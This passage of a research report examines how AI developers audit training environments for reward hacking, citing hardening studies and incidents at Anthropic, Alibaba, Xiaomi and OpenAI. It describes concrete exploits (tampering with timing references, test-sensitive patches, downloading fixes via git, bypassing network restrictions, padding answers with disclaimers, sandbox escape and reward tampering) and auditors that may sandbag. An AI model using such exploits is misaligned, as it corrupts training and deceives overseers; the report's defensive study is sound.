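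An attack on a KernelBench task in the June study suggests why source access helps. The verifier calculates the speed-up by dividing the reference program's time by the new program's. Flash had read this code, and it slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own. It searched the computer's memory for the reference program and made it do useless calculations before each timed run, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862. Flash succeeded with this method twice when it had source access. None of the 49 attacks on the same task without source access used it, even though an attacker could work it out from the definition of a speed-up.

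A hacker that can read the source may also find exploits that no policy would ever find, and repairing those is wasted work. Zhong and colleagues therefore told their hacker to ignore any exploit that it had almost no chance of discovering without the code. In the October study, the instructions that Zeng and colleagues quote included no such restriction and encouraged the hacker to use the source.

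The June study tested source access and shared repairs on Terminal Bench, separately and together. Source access alone reduced the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's unhinted attacks from 42.3% to 24.0%, shared repairs alone reduced it to 22.3%, and the two together reduced it to 16.9%. Each measure alone was therefore about equally useful against unhinted attacks.

When repairs were shared but source code was unavailable, hardening made attacks based on known exploits more successful. Their success rate rose from 42.9% to 50.7%, excluding honest solutions, which a language model had filtered out. Zhong and colleagues suggest that Flash never tried this sort of tampering without the source code, so the repairs didn't address it, and that the extra scripts in the repaired verifiers gave attackers more places to tamper. An environment can therefore become easier to exploit even when the weaker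 auditor sees only improvement.

### The cost to honest solutions

A repair can also reduce attacks by making the task harder for everyone. The June study produced an extreme case on KernelBench, where Zhong and colleagues saved time by checking each repair only against the reference solution, without a solver agent. The fixer blocked a standard PyTorch function for loading custom GPU programs. Most honest solutions need that function, but the reference solution never uses it. The final verifier stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution.

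They then showed Flash an honest solution that had failed and asked it to relax the verifier as little as possible. This restored the honest success rate to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Opus 4.7, and no attacks succeeded against the final version. In the KernelBench table above, the rates for the loop with both additions come from this relaxed verifier. But when they made the same change to the version from round 5, Gemini's unhinted attack success rate rose from 0% to 61%, because the excessive restrictions had been blocking many of the attacks at that stage.

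In the June study, repairs to Terminal Bench tasks made some honest solutions fail, even though a solver agent checked each repair. Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the agent had to debug a logistic regression program. The fixer added a test that compared the program's intermediate calculations with those of the reference program. This stopped agents from faking the result, but it also rejected solutions that legitimately improved the method.

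The stricter checks in the October study kept honest success rates on Terminal Bench within about two percentage points of the original rates. Without any checks on repairs, Opus 5's honest success rate dropped to 71.2%, with most of the loss in the first two rounds. A solver's fresh attempt could reveal a faulty repair even when all the stored solutions passed. After one repair to an image-classifier task, all 11 stored solutions passed but a new one failed, because the verifier no longer received a file that the new solution needed. The fixer restored the file and kept its defence against the exploit.

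Results were again worse on SETA, where Opus 5's honest success rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3% and Gemini's from 92.5% to 84.5%. Some of the lost successes may have been shortcuts, since Zeng and colleagues counted any full reward without having a judge check whether the work was honest. If most were genuine, hardening has a drawback in training. Models hack more when tasks are harder to solve honestly, so a repair that blocks one exploit but also rejects good solutions increases the policy's incentive to find another.

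### Prompted attackers and trained policies

In both studies, the stronger attackers were finished models following a prompt, with no training on the environments they attacked. In the October study, each made three attempts per task, starting afresh every time. A policy in training makes many more attempts, and the algorithm reinforces whatever earns reward.

Three failed attempts are weak evidence that a policy with that advantage cannot exploit a task. Opus 5 failed all three unhinted attempts at 84 of the 102 hardened Terminal Bench tasks. If it could exploit one of these tasks 10% of the time, it would still have a 73% chance of failing three times in a row. At the same rate, a group of 16 training rollouts would contain at least one success 81% of the time, and if the other rollouts failed, that success would receive a large advantage.

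On terminal tasks, the studies also counted an attack as successful only if it earned full reward, so they left out attacks that would earn partial credit in SETA training. A policy could use that credit to learn what a verifier accepts without reading its code.

In other ways, a prompted attacker is a harsher test than training, because it is told to cheat. A policy in training may solve the task honestly for a whole run and never look for an exploit. The 10% in the example would be much lower for such a policy, at least at first.

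Zeng and colleagues leave using their loop during reinforcement learning to future work, so neither study measured how often a policy trained in hardened environments hacks them. For a policy about as capable as Opus 5, the unhinted rate of 12.1% probably underestimates what training could eventually find on those Terminal Bench tasks, and the 63.1% rate with source access probably overestimates it. A cautious developer should plan for the higher figure, because a long run gives the policy time to learn much of what it could have learned from the source code.

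## Whether the strongest available model closes the gap

A developer who distrusts a weak probe could audit with the best model available, tell it to cheat and give it many attempts. This would cost little compared with the training run and would narrow the gap in skill. But the policy would keep the advantage it gets from reinforcement, and the developer would need some way to tell whether the auditor was searching as well as it could.

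### A survey of terminal tasks

Early in 2026, Bercovich and colleagues ran a similar audit on 1,860 terminal tasks from five public collections. Their attackers were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which were among the leading models at the time. None of them could see the verifiers' source code. In the first round, they made more than 40,000 attempts, an average of over 21 per task, and found apparent exploits in 395 tasks. Further attacks and checks confirmed exploits in 331 of those tasks.

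Members of the same team have since published two different counts of hackable tasks. In June, Zhong and colleagues counted 323 of 1,968 (16%). In October, Zeng and colleagues counted 409 of 1,860 (22%). The count changed most for Terminal Bench 2.0, rising from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. Yet both papers use the same three attackers and report the same number of successful attacks, 3,632.

The totals differ because some tasks appear in more than one collection, and the June total includes 108 duplicates. Out of 1,860 tasks, 323 would be 17%, so the duplicates explain only about one percentage point of the difference.

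The 86 extra hackable tasks are harder to explain. They all come from the Terminal Bench family, while SETA's count stays at 238. Zeng and colleagues don't explain the increase in their description of the survey. The 3,632 attacks can't be the evidence for all 409 tasks, because they came from only 331 tasks in the original dataset. Even the 395 candidates from the first round are too few to account for 409. One guess is that the team added tasks that fell to later attacks on Terminal Bench and left the number of attacks unchanged. It is safest to treat both figures as minimums, since a task counts as hackable only once an attacker has broken it.

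### What the survey missed

Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the attackers used in the survey, later broke many of the tasks that the survey had cleared. Zhong and colleagues used 77 Terminal Bench tasks in their hardening experiments, and the survey had found exploits in 28 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro made three attempts at the unrepaired version of each task and passed the verifier on about 43. A language model judged some of these passes to be honest solutions, which left about 36 tasks with a real exploit.

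The researchers repeated the attacks for two variants of the experiment. Over all three runs, or about nine attempts per task, Gemini broke about 51 of the 77 tasks. Gemini was one of the models used in the survey, yet it exploited at least 23 of the 49 tasks that the survey had cleared.

Going from three attempts to nine, with the same model and instructions, found exploits in about 15 more tasks. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the survey averaged more than 21 attempts per task. Those attempts were spread over several models and several wordings of the instruction to cheat, and some combinations may have worked much worse than others. The later prompt told the model not to solve the task the normal way and warned that a legitimate solution would not count. The two studies may also have used different criteria to distinguish exploits from honest solutions.

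More attempts by Gemini would probably have brought diminishing returns. It succeeded in 35.7% of the pooled attempts. At that rate on every task, nine attempts would have broken about 98% of the tasks, but Gemini broke only 66%. Many of the remaining tasks probably required an exploit that Gemini was unlikely to find, however often it tried. A stronger attacker may find it, as Claude Opus 5 apparently did on many of the Terminal Bench tasks that Gemini failed to break in the October study.

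### Stronger attackers on code repair

Rajan's audit of code-repair environments, which covers 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two Python projects, shows what a stronger model adds when the prompt stays the same. The attacking model receives the bug report, the tests the fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which it is instructed to avoid. It then proposes up to three wrong patches that should pass the tests.

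Claude Sonnet 4 got at least one patch past the tests on 14 tasks. On three of these, comparison with the reference showed that every passing patch was the correct fix, which left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. One exploit checks which function called it and behaves differently when the caller is one of two tests. Another sets a database's encryption options only for the exact file names that appear in the test.

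Rajan then gave the same tasks to the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table shows its average over three runs.

| Attacker | Tasks with a confirmed exploit | Tasks where the exploit fails on an input in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 without the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the stricter measure, and it is safer to rely on because nobody read Sonnet 5.5's patches by hand. The stronger model hacked about 2.6 times as many tasks on either measure.

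In its first run, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 tasks, at least 17 of which Sonnet 4 had failed to hack. An audit by Sonnet 4 would therefore have cleared at least 60% of the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked. The two models are more than one release apart, so a developer who audits with its latest model before training the next would probably miss a smaller share. The audit with the stronger model was also cheap, at $3.32 for two runs, one with the reference fix and one without.

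High benchmark scores on flagged tasks are poor evidence that the flags are right, so they are a poor substitute for running every exploit to validate such an audit. Models should do unusually well on hackable tasks, and Rajan found that 134 public submissions passed the 28 hackable tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. But most of that difference arose because these were tasks where Sonnet 5.5 could get past the tests at all. Even Sonnet 4's unchecked list, which included three false alarms, showed a gap of 14 points.

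Environments that people have repaired still need to be tested with a strong attacker. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, which left 642. Rajan sampled 100 of these, and Sonnet 5.5 still hacked 23. It had two attempts at each task, one with access to the tests and one without. Some of the 23 may be tasks the maintainers had not changed.

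A strong attacker can also miss faults that a much cruder method finds. Terminal-Bench-Science is a collection of tasks with scientific outputs, such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. Rajan gave an agent built on Sonnet 5.5 an hour per task and told it to try at least three kinds of attack. The agent earned no reward on any of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan also took the correct outputs for 40 tasks, corrupted them in simple ways such as scaling or shuffling rows, and ran the 780 corrupted outputs through the real verifiers. Five verifiers accepted output that was clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when other required values were not numbers.

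The agent had finished four of those five tasks and exploited none of them. It was looking for shortcuts, whereas the corrupted outputs tested how much error a verifier tolerates. That tolerance matters in training because a policy can earn reward for a wrong answer without looking for an exploit.

### Auditors that don't cheat when told to

A strong auditor is of little use if it spends its attempts solving the task honestly. In the second round of the survey by Bercovich and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 earned reward more often than the other two attackers, but nearly half of its passes were honest solutions.

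| Attacker | Attempts | Exploits | Honest solutions | No reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,462 | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,163 | 69% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,664 | 61% | 9% | 30% |

All these attempts were on tasks that at least one model had exploited. The models made different numbers of attempts, so small differences mean little, but the difference between 42% and 2% is too large to ignore. Opus may have been reluctant to cheat, or it may have found the honest solution easier. Either way, an auditor learns nothing about the verifier's flaws from an honest solution. An auditor using only Opus would have needed about one and a half times as many attempts to find the same number of exploits as one using only Gemini.

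Sometimes the attacker model isn't shown the solution it is supposed to avoid. When Rajan hid the reference fix from Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing patches (31%) matched that fix, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when the reference was visible. The model labelled one of the 28 as the minimal true fix. Sonnet 5.5 may have memorized some of the fixes, which are public.

Showing the auditor an excerpt of the reference is an easy way to find exploits in more tasks. It raised the share of tasks with a confirmed exploit from 32.0% to 57.8%. But the excerpt gives the auditor information about the task that a policy would not have, so a policy may never find some of the extra exploits during training.

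A model may also refuse to look for exploits. Zhong and colleagues tried to prevent this on KernelBench by describing the work as research into more robust benchmarks and asking for the highest speed-up by any means. They didn't compare this with a plainer request, so it isn't clear how much the explanation helped.

Deliberate underperformance would be harder to detect, because a model that hid its ability to cheat would leave the same record of failed attempts as one that lacked it. Using auditing models from several developers gives some protection, since they are less likely to hold back on the same tasks. Another option is to train the auditing model to cheat and test whether it still fails.

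### Probes trained to hack

*Investigating reward hacking* describes an experiment in which EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained models to hack. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed verifier, and one secure verifier covers them all, so a program that passes the flawed verifier but fails the secure one is probably a hack. Some exploits take no skill, such as adding a particular comment, while others are difficult for open models, such as altering the test inputs so that the verifier calculates the expected answers from the wrong data. Every problem description contains a disguised hint, for example in an error message, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

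The researchers fine-tuned four open models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. When the prompt didn't mention exploits, GPT-OSS-20B used them in about 25% of cases, but Qwen's rate fell below 5%. A developer using the fine-tuned Qwen to test an environment would therefore still have to tell it to look for exploits.

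A success rate of 35% is low for an audit, given that every problem contained an exploit and a hint. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. There were a few exceptions, including an exploit in which a program replaces real functionality with a mock, which both models showed some ability to find only after training. Training seems to do more to induce hacking and make it reliable than to add missing skill, so a weak model trained to hack is not a substitute for a strong one.

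Fine-tuning on 371 examples is a small job, although EleutherAI doesn't give its cost. The experiment used relatively small open models and exploits the researchers had planted. It was designed to study how a tendency to hack spreads from one type of exploit to another, so it doesn't test an audit at a developer's scale.

Before this experiment, EleutherAI had tried to produce hacking with reinforcement learning alone, mainly in Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The researchers rejected that prompt as unrealistic because they were studying how hacking arises in ordinary training, but this reason doesn't apply to auditors, who can use the prompt to find exploits.

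This makes a preliminary training run more attractive as an audit. In one version, developers prompt the model to exploit the environment and to write a fixed marker, followed by an explanation, whenever it does so. They search the rollouts for the marker, check the claimed exploits, repair the environment and continue training until no new exploits appear. They then discard the model and start the real run with an ordinary prompt. The preliminary run reinforces the exploits the model finds, which a prompted probe does not, and the instruction means developers don't have to wait for the model to start cheating unprompted.

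The method has worked in an informal trial in one environment, but that was not a test at scale. A preliminary run as long as the real one would roughly double the cost of reinforcement learning, adding another $2.6 million for the larger model in *MiMo-V2.6*. A shorter run should be enough to find exploits that need only an incentive to appear, such as self-praise in CHERRL, but it could miss those that develop in stages.

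The markers also cover only the exploits that the model recognises as exploits. If a model already flatters its readers and the verifier rewards flattery, training may strengthen the habit without the model labelling it. Developers could add a bonus to the reward for each valid label and deduct a little for each false one, but someone would have to check the labels, and the bonus wouldn't expose habits the model doesn't notice. Developers would therefore also need to check a sample of unlabelled rollouts that earned reward.

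### Auditors of the same generation

The best model available before a run will usually be one generation older than the policy. Zhong and colleagues accept that their method can only repair exploits that its attacker finds, but they argue that this is less worrying when the attacker and the policy belong to the same generation, because the two should then find much the same attacks. They recommend the method for audits where the attacker and the policy are the same class of model, and they would update the attacker periodically for later generations.

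The three runs of Sonnet 5.5 in Rajan's audit give a rough idea of the best case for this argument, because the attackers were identical. The model hacked 28, 29 and 28 tasks, but only 21 of them in all three runs. It hacked another eight in two runs and six in only one. Two runs therefore had about 24 hacked tasks in common on average. If one run had been the audit and another the policy, the audit would have cleared about one in six of the tasks that the policy hacked.

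A more thorough audit would have missed fewer exploits. But a policy never stays identical to its auditor for long, because training changes its skills and habits. Even models of the same generation can behave very differently, as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did when given the same order to cheat. On KernelBench, repairs that Gemini 3 Flash made without source access or shared repairs sharply cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate without hints but left Claude Opus 4.7's unchanged. The argument that the strongest available model closes the gap is therefore most convincing when the auditor is a recent checkpoint of the policy itself.

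Similarity also has a drawback, because an auditor that tries the same strategies as the policy overlooks the same exploits. The policy may still find one of these during a long training run. A model from another developer is therefore a useful second auditor, even if it is weaker.

### Repeating the audit during the run

Developers could keep the auditor close to the policy by repeating the audit during training. At set intervals, they would save a checkpoint, show it the verifiers' source code, tell it to cheat in a sample of environments, and fix whatever it exploited. Zeng and colleagues suggest that repairs could keep pace with the policy this way, but they haven't tested it.

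The sample should favour tasks that the policy rarely passes and tasks on which its pass rate has suddenly jumped. If the policy has already begun to use an exploit, repairing the environment stops further reward for it but doesn't remove what the policy has learned, so the developer may have to go back to a checkpoint from before the exploit appeared. A bad repair in the middle of a run can also do damage, because the policy immediately starts losing reward for good work.

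Frequent audits help only if each is thorough. Suppose a policy's success rate with some exploit rises from one in 10,000 attempts to one in 1,000 and then to one in 100. An audit of 100 attempts at each stage would miss the exploit 99%, 90% and 37% of the time. By the last stage, the exploit would already be appearing in ordinary rollouts if the policy had any tendency to use it. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of missing it at the middle stage falls from 90% to 37%.

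Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Ten full audits of SETA would cost about $75,000 at the price Zeng and colleagues paid for a weak model. A strong checkpoint would cost more to run, and the training run might have to wait while the environments are repaired.

Checking rollouts that have already earned reward takes even less work. Rajan applied the comparison with a reference fix to public training data, where developers had kept an agent's attempts because they passed the tests. Of 873 attempts from the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference on a case described in the bug report. A reviewing model classified 6.9% as wrong fixes, and two reviews together gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. One patch checked for the random numbers that the test would generate and returned answers from a table.

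Rajan later checked a sample of 384 rewarded attempts published by NVIDIA and found nine wrong fixes (2.3%), at a cost of $2.51. Two of the nine came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated work, so a patch could ignore the reported bug and still earn full reward. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because models wrote the test inputs and made all the judgements. The method needs a reference solution and finds only exploits that are already earning reward. But it could run continuously alongside the attacks by checkpoints, and it doesn't depend on a model's willingness to cheat.

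### What a safety margin would require

An audit has a safety margin only if its attacker is better at finding exploits than the policy will be by the next audit. A developer training its best model yet can't get this advantage from model strength alone. It has to come from extra information (the verifier's source code, the reference solution or a record of earlier exploits), training the attacker to cheat, or many more attempts. Source code can help a great deal. In the October study, Gemini 3.1 Pro broke more Terminal Bench tasks with the source code than the stronger Opus 5 did without it.

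The developer would also have to measure how often the auditor misses an exploit. They could start with *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which plants known exploits in 89 terminal tasks and records when an agent uses one. The exploits are of two common kinds, hidden solutions and tests that the agent can read. The benchmark is meant to measure how often agents hack, but a developer could run an auditor on it and count the misses. If the auditor found an exploit in all 89 tasks, its miss rate for exploits of these kinds would probably be below about 3.3%.

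The developer could learn little from that result about an exploit as complex as a counterfeit display driver. In a better test, the developer would plant exploits of varying difficulty, including some that the auditor can't yet carry out. The developer could then see at what difficulty the auditor starts to fail and compare that level with what the policy can do.

Repeated audits of the same tasks give another estimate. Ecologists use a formula by Anne Chao to estimate how many species a survey missed, based on how many were seen only once and how many twice. Sonnet 5.5 hacked six tasks in only one of its three runs and eight tasks in two, so the formula gives 6² ÷ (2 × 8), or about two more tasks that it would eventually hack if the runs continued. Further runs would therefore add little. But Sonnet 4's total might also have levelled off well below the number of tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could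 hack, so an auditor that has stopped finding exploits may only have reached its own limit.

A developer could estimate how much an audit will miss by rerunning old audits with each new model and recording what share of the new model's exploits the old model had missed. For Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5.5, that share was at least 60%. If a coming run is likely to improve the policy by a similar amount, the current auditor will probably miss a similar share, unless source access or extra attempts make up the difference. The developer could also run a new audit whenever the policy's scores on honest tasks pass those of the last auditor, instead of auditing on fixed dates.

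## What developers report from their own training runs

Researchers rarely get to audit an environment, train a leading model in it and publish what the audit missed. Developers routinely audit environments and train leading models in them, and a few have described exploits that got past their checks. This evidence is less controlled than an experiment, but it comes from full-scale training runs.

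### Anthropic's environment reviews

Anthropic published the fullest account on 31 August 2026. It goes back to Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. Anthropic noticed only late in training that this model tended to reward hack, and then started building tools to monitor what its models learn. Over several generations, these tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of all environments before and during training runs.

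In February 2026, Anthropic noticed two habits during the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. The policy wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers and caveats to its answers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the policy learned these habits, and changed the environments to stop it learning them again.

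Neither habit takes much skill. An auditor who told an older model to get the highest score it could would probably have been able to find that the honesty reward gave higher scores for disclaimers. The notes to the reviewer would have been harder to catch before the run. The policy learned to write them in environments whose prompts included a reviewer, then carried the habit over to others. An auditor who attacks each environment separately could find nothing wrong with the ones the habit spread to, because it didn't start there.

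A staff shortage partly caused the backlog of unvetted environments that spring. A person had to make a decision about each environment that the automated review flagged, and hacks and misconfigurations accumulated faster than staff could filter or fix them.

Anthropic also found that in some runs it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning from auditors, who read the chain of thought for signs of cheating. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

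In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it rebuilt the underlying software and wrote a specification that every reward and environment now has to meet. The people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it, and every repaired environment needed recertification before returning to training. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix during this period for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration.

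Those environments were already in the production mix, so earlier reviews had either passed them or flagged them without effect. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the flags concerned exploits or which models had reviewed the environments before, so the 10% figure is not an estimate of how many exploits a weak auditor misses.

### Alarms that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic failed to detect some flawed environments. In other cases, automated monitors flagged an environment but human reviewers dismissed the flag as a false alarm, so the environment stayed in training longer than it should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

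Such mistakes are easy to make when most environments are sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and a monitor flags 90 of them along with 180 of the 900 sound ones. Reviewers see two false alarms for every correct flag. If they dismiss 30% of the correct flags, 27 flawed environments stay in training, along with the 10 that the monitor missed.

In this example, a monitor that caught 95 of the 100 would reduce the total of 37 by only three or four, while halving the share of real alarms that reviewers dismiss would reduce it by 13 or 14. A stronger model would help more if it also raised fewer false alarms, or if it attacked the environment and produced a working exploit, which is much harder to dismiss than a warning.

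### Network bypasses by Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports how often the policy hacked in one particular way. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training process. Tools built on the older Claude Opus 4.6 summarised the transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Several researchers then read summaries and related transcripts at many points in the run.

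In a few rollouts, the policy got around its environment's network restrictions and downloaded data from the internet that let it skip the work. It tried this in about 0.05% of rollouts and succeeded in about 0.01%. The policy also gained other access that its environment was supposed to block, for example by reaching a command line from an interface that offered only a graphical screen. The monitoring tool flagged such access in about 0.2% of rollouts.

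At a rate of 0.01%, by the miss formula, an auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing a successful bypass. Attempts are five times as common, so about 6,000 rollouts would give the same chance of seeing one. Training runs produce far more rollouts than either figure. In *MiMo-V2.6*, the policy produced about 25,000 at every training step. At Mythos Preview's rate, two or three of those would include a successful bypass.

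However, these rates describe a policy that nobody had told to look for a bypass. When it did try, it succeeded about one time in five. If a probe tried every time and succeeded at the same rate, 14 attempts would give it a 95% chance of at least one success. It would probably need more, because the policy may have tried mainly where a bypass looked feasible. Telling the probe to cheat could still save an auditor thousands of rollouts. Anthropic has some direct evidence that this works. In a separate test, another model explicitly asked Mythos Preview to find a bypass, and Mythos Preview used the same technique that had appeared in training.

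Opus 4.6 only read transcripts and did not attack the environments. Anthropic doesn't say whether it could have carried out the bypass, so the case doesn't show how much a weaker auditor would have missed. If Opus 4.6 failed to recognise some bypasses, the true rates are higher than reported.

The success rate could also vary widely between environments. If all the successes came from the 1% of rollouts in environments where a bypass was easiest, the rate there would be 1%, or 100 times the average.

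In Anthropic's tests on coding tasks with no honest solution, Mythos Preview hacked less often than any earlier Claude model. Anthropic also tested an early version for misalignment for 24 hours before letting staff use it in tools like Claude Code, and the testers recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviours appeared only later, when Anthropic monitored staff use of the model. Anthropic says this was partly because those behaviours are rare, so finding them takes many transcripts, and because very long tasks are hard to simulate. The 24-hour test examined the model rather than its environments, but an environment audit is also limited by how few attempts it can examine.

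### Git histories at Alibaba and Xiaomi

Alibaba's Qwen team saw exploits appear after it had closed a known leak. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to fix real bugs in projects from GitHub, a site that hosts software code. Each environment contains a copy of a project from before the bug was fixed. If the copy also includes the project's later history, the agent can use the command `git log --all` to find the answer. The team knew about this leak from earlier work, so it removed the remotes, branches and tags, which are the parts of the copy that lead to later versions.

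In the later stages of training, the policy found other ways to get the answer. It tried to reconnect its copy to GitHub with `git remote add`, or to download the project's history with `git clone` or `curl`. The team blocked any command that contained both a link to the repository and a network keyword such as `git` or `curl`, and told the agent which action was prohibited. It kept network access on because agents also need it to install software and read documentation. The team then inspected rollouts by hand and concluded that the hacking had effectively stopped.

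The team links the new exploits to the model's growing capability. The timing fits, but the same training also reinforced whatever earned reward, which could also explain the exploits. `git clone` is one of the first commands people learn in Git, so the starting policy could almost certainly have used it. The first fix removed a leak that was already on record, much as a scripted probe tests a list of known exploits. A fairly weak model told to find the solution by any means would probably have tried to download it.

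Before training, the team also estimated how often attempts at each task would pass, and dropped the tasks that were too easy. A filter like this can't remove a leak that the starting policy doesn't use, because the task still looks suitably difficult. An agent might also get around the later blocking rule by saving the link in a file with one command and downloading from it with another, or by installing a newer release of the same project that already contains the fix. The team doesn't report either trick, but a policy trained to earn reward could find them.

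Xiaomi's environments may have had the original, simpler leak. CMLKevin and Sun (2026) claim in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two-thirds of the environments released with MiMo-V2.6 leaked information through Git logs. They link to a Vals AI post about reward hacking in MiMo but don't explain how the figure was reached. They are seeking donations and partners for an auditing team, which gives them an interest in the problem.

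Xiaomi, by contrast, reports that it removed later commits, the saved changes in a Git history. Both statements could be true if the released environments differ from the ones used in training, or if the removal was incomplete, since Git can keep a commit's data even after someone deletes its branch. The two-thirds figure is therefore unconfirmed, and even if right, it doesn't show how often the policy read the logs.

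A script can check for this leak without a strong attacker, by listing every commit stored in the copy and looking for any that came after the task's starting point. CMLKevin and Sun say, based on conversations with employees, that Chinese developers put too few people on auditing environments. Project leads want their senior researchers to work on capabilities, and many people consider delays too expensive. If that is right, time for routine checks might help these developers more than a better auditing model would.

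### Which failures a stronger auditor could prevent

During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly sealed test environment through an unknown flaw and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI and two outside research firms published reports on the incident in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The incident doesn't show how well OpenAI audits its training environments, but a list of known exploits would not have contained the flaw.

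After that incident and several of its own, Anthropic asked outside evaluators to let the model under test try to escape before the evaluation begins. The attempt takes place without internet access and under close human supervision. Evaluators can use the model itself as the auditor because it already exists, unlike the policy that a training run has yet to produce.

Most of the failures that developers describe did not clearly require a stronger auditor:

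| Case | Main cause | What would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Network bypasses by Mythos Preview | A rare exploit, possibly beyond older models | A strong probe told to find a way out |
| Downloads of the fix in Qwen's training | Exploits outside the known list | A prompted model, perhaps a weak one |
| Disclaimers that earned an honesty reward | A flaw in the reward | Any capable model told to maximise the reward |
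| Real alarms that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed | Flags ignored | Working exploits and fewer false alarms |
| Anthropic's backlog in spring 2026 | Volume of environments | Faster review or fewer new environments |
| Git logs in Xiaomi's environments, if confirmed | A simple leak | A script |
| Chains of thought exposed to the reward | A software fault | A routine test of the training software |

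Only the network bypasses look much like a capability gap in the strict sense, and even there the evidence is incomplete. Published cases probably understate how often such a gap is the cause. An exploit that only the strongest policy can devise is also likely to be hard for a developer's monitors to recognise, so it may never be reported. Dismissed alarms and simple leaks are easier to identify afterwards.

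### Exploits that nobody has counted

No developer appears to have published how the number of exploits its audits missed varied with the strength of the auditor. Xiaomi comes closest. It used attacking agents to screen environments before training, acknowledges that the policy may find shortcuts the screening missed, and reports a confirmed hacking rate below 2%. That rate doesn't show how many exploits the screening missed, because the policy could use one missed exploit many times and never find ten others. It also doesn't show whether stronger screening agents would have missed fewer.

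Anthropic may already have some of the data needed for a proper count of missed exploits. To study the effects of reward hacking, it trained a model on 80 real environments. A policy had hacked some of these during a real run, and quality reviewers had found others hackable. Anthropic doesn't say how many belong to each group. If it published that split, along with which model audited each environment and what the audit found, outsiders could start to estimate how much its audits miss.

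The experiment also suggests that missed exploits can affect a model's behavior beyond the tasks that contain them. The trained model was strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other computers and tampered with its own reward function. It behaved much better before this training. However, training on 80 hackable environments involves far more reward hacking than a few missed exploits in a large collection would, so the experiment can't show how much harm one missed exploit does.

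Comparing reports across model generations also can't show whether newer models hack more. Anthropic has expanded its monitoring as its models have advanced, so a rise in reported hacks may mean that the newer model hacks more or that the monitoring catches more. A developer that barely monitors its runs will have few hacks to report, even if its models hack often.

Even a very large search after training can miss exploits it wasn't designed to detect. In a later assessment of its security incidents, Anthropic describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement-learning environments. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found no incidents as severe as the four Anthropic already knew about. But it would not have found a policy that pads its answers with disclaimers, because padding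 doesn't involve internet access.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads the model's chain of thought, would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance. As a developer, it is well informed about this, but its statement doesn't separate the difficulty of finding exploits from that of fixing them.

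Outside investigators could check such claims if they had enough access. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to run classifiers over training data, which would show how often similar incidents occurred during training. If they could also see the earlier audits, they could match each hack with the probe that had cleared the environment and count the misses separately for weak and strong probes.
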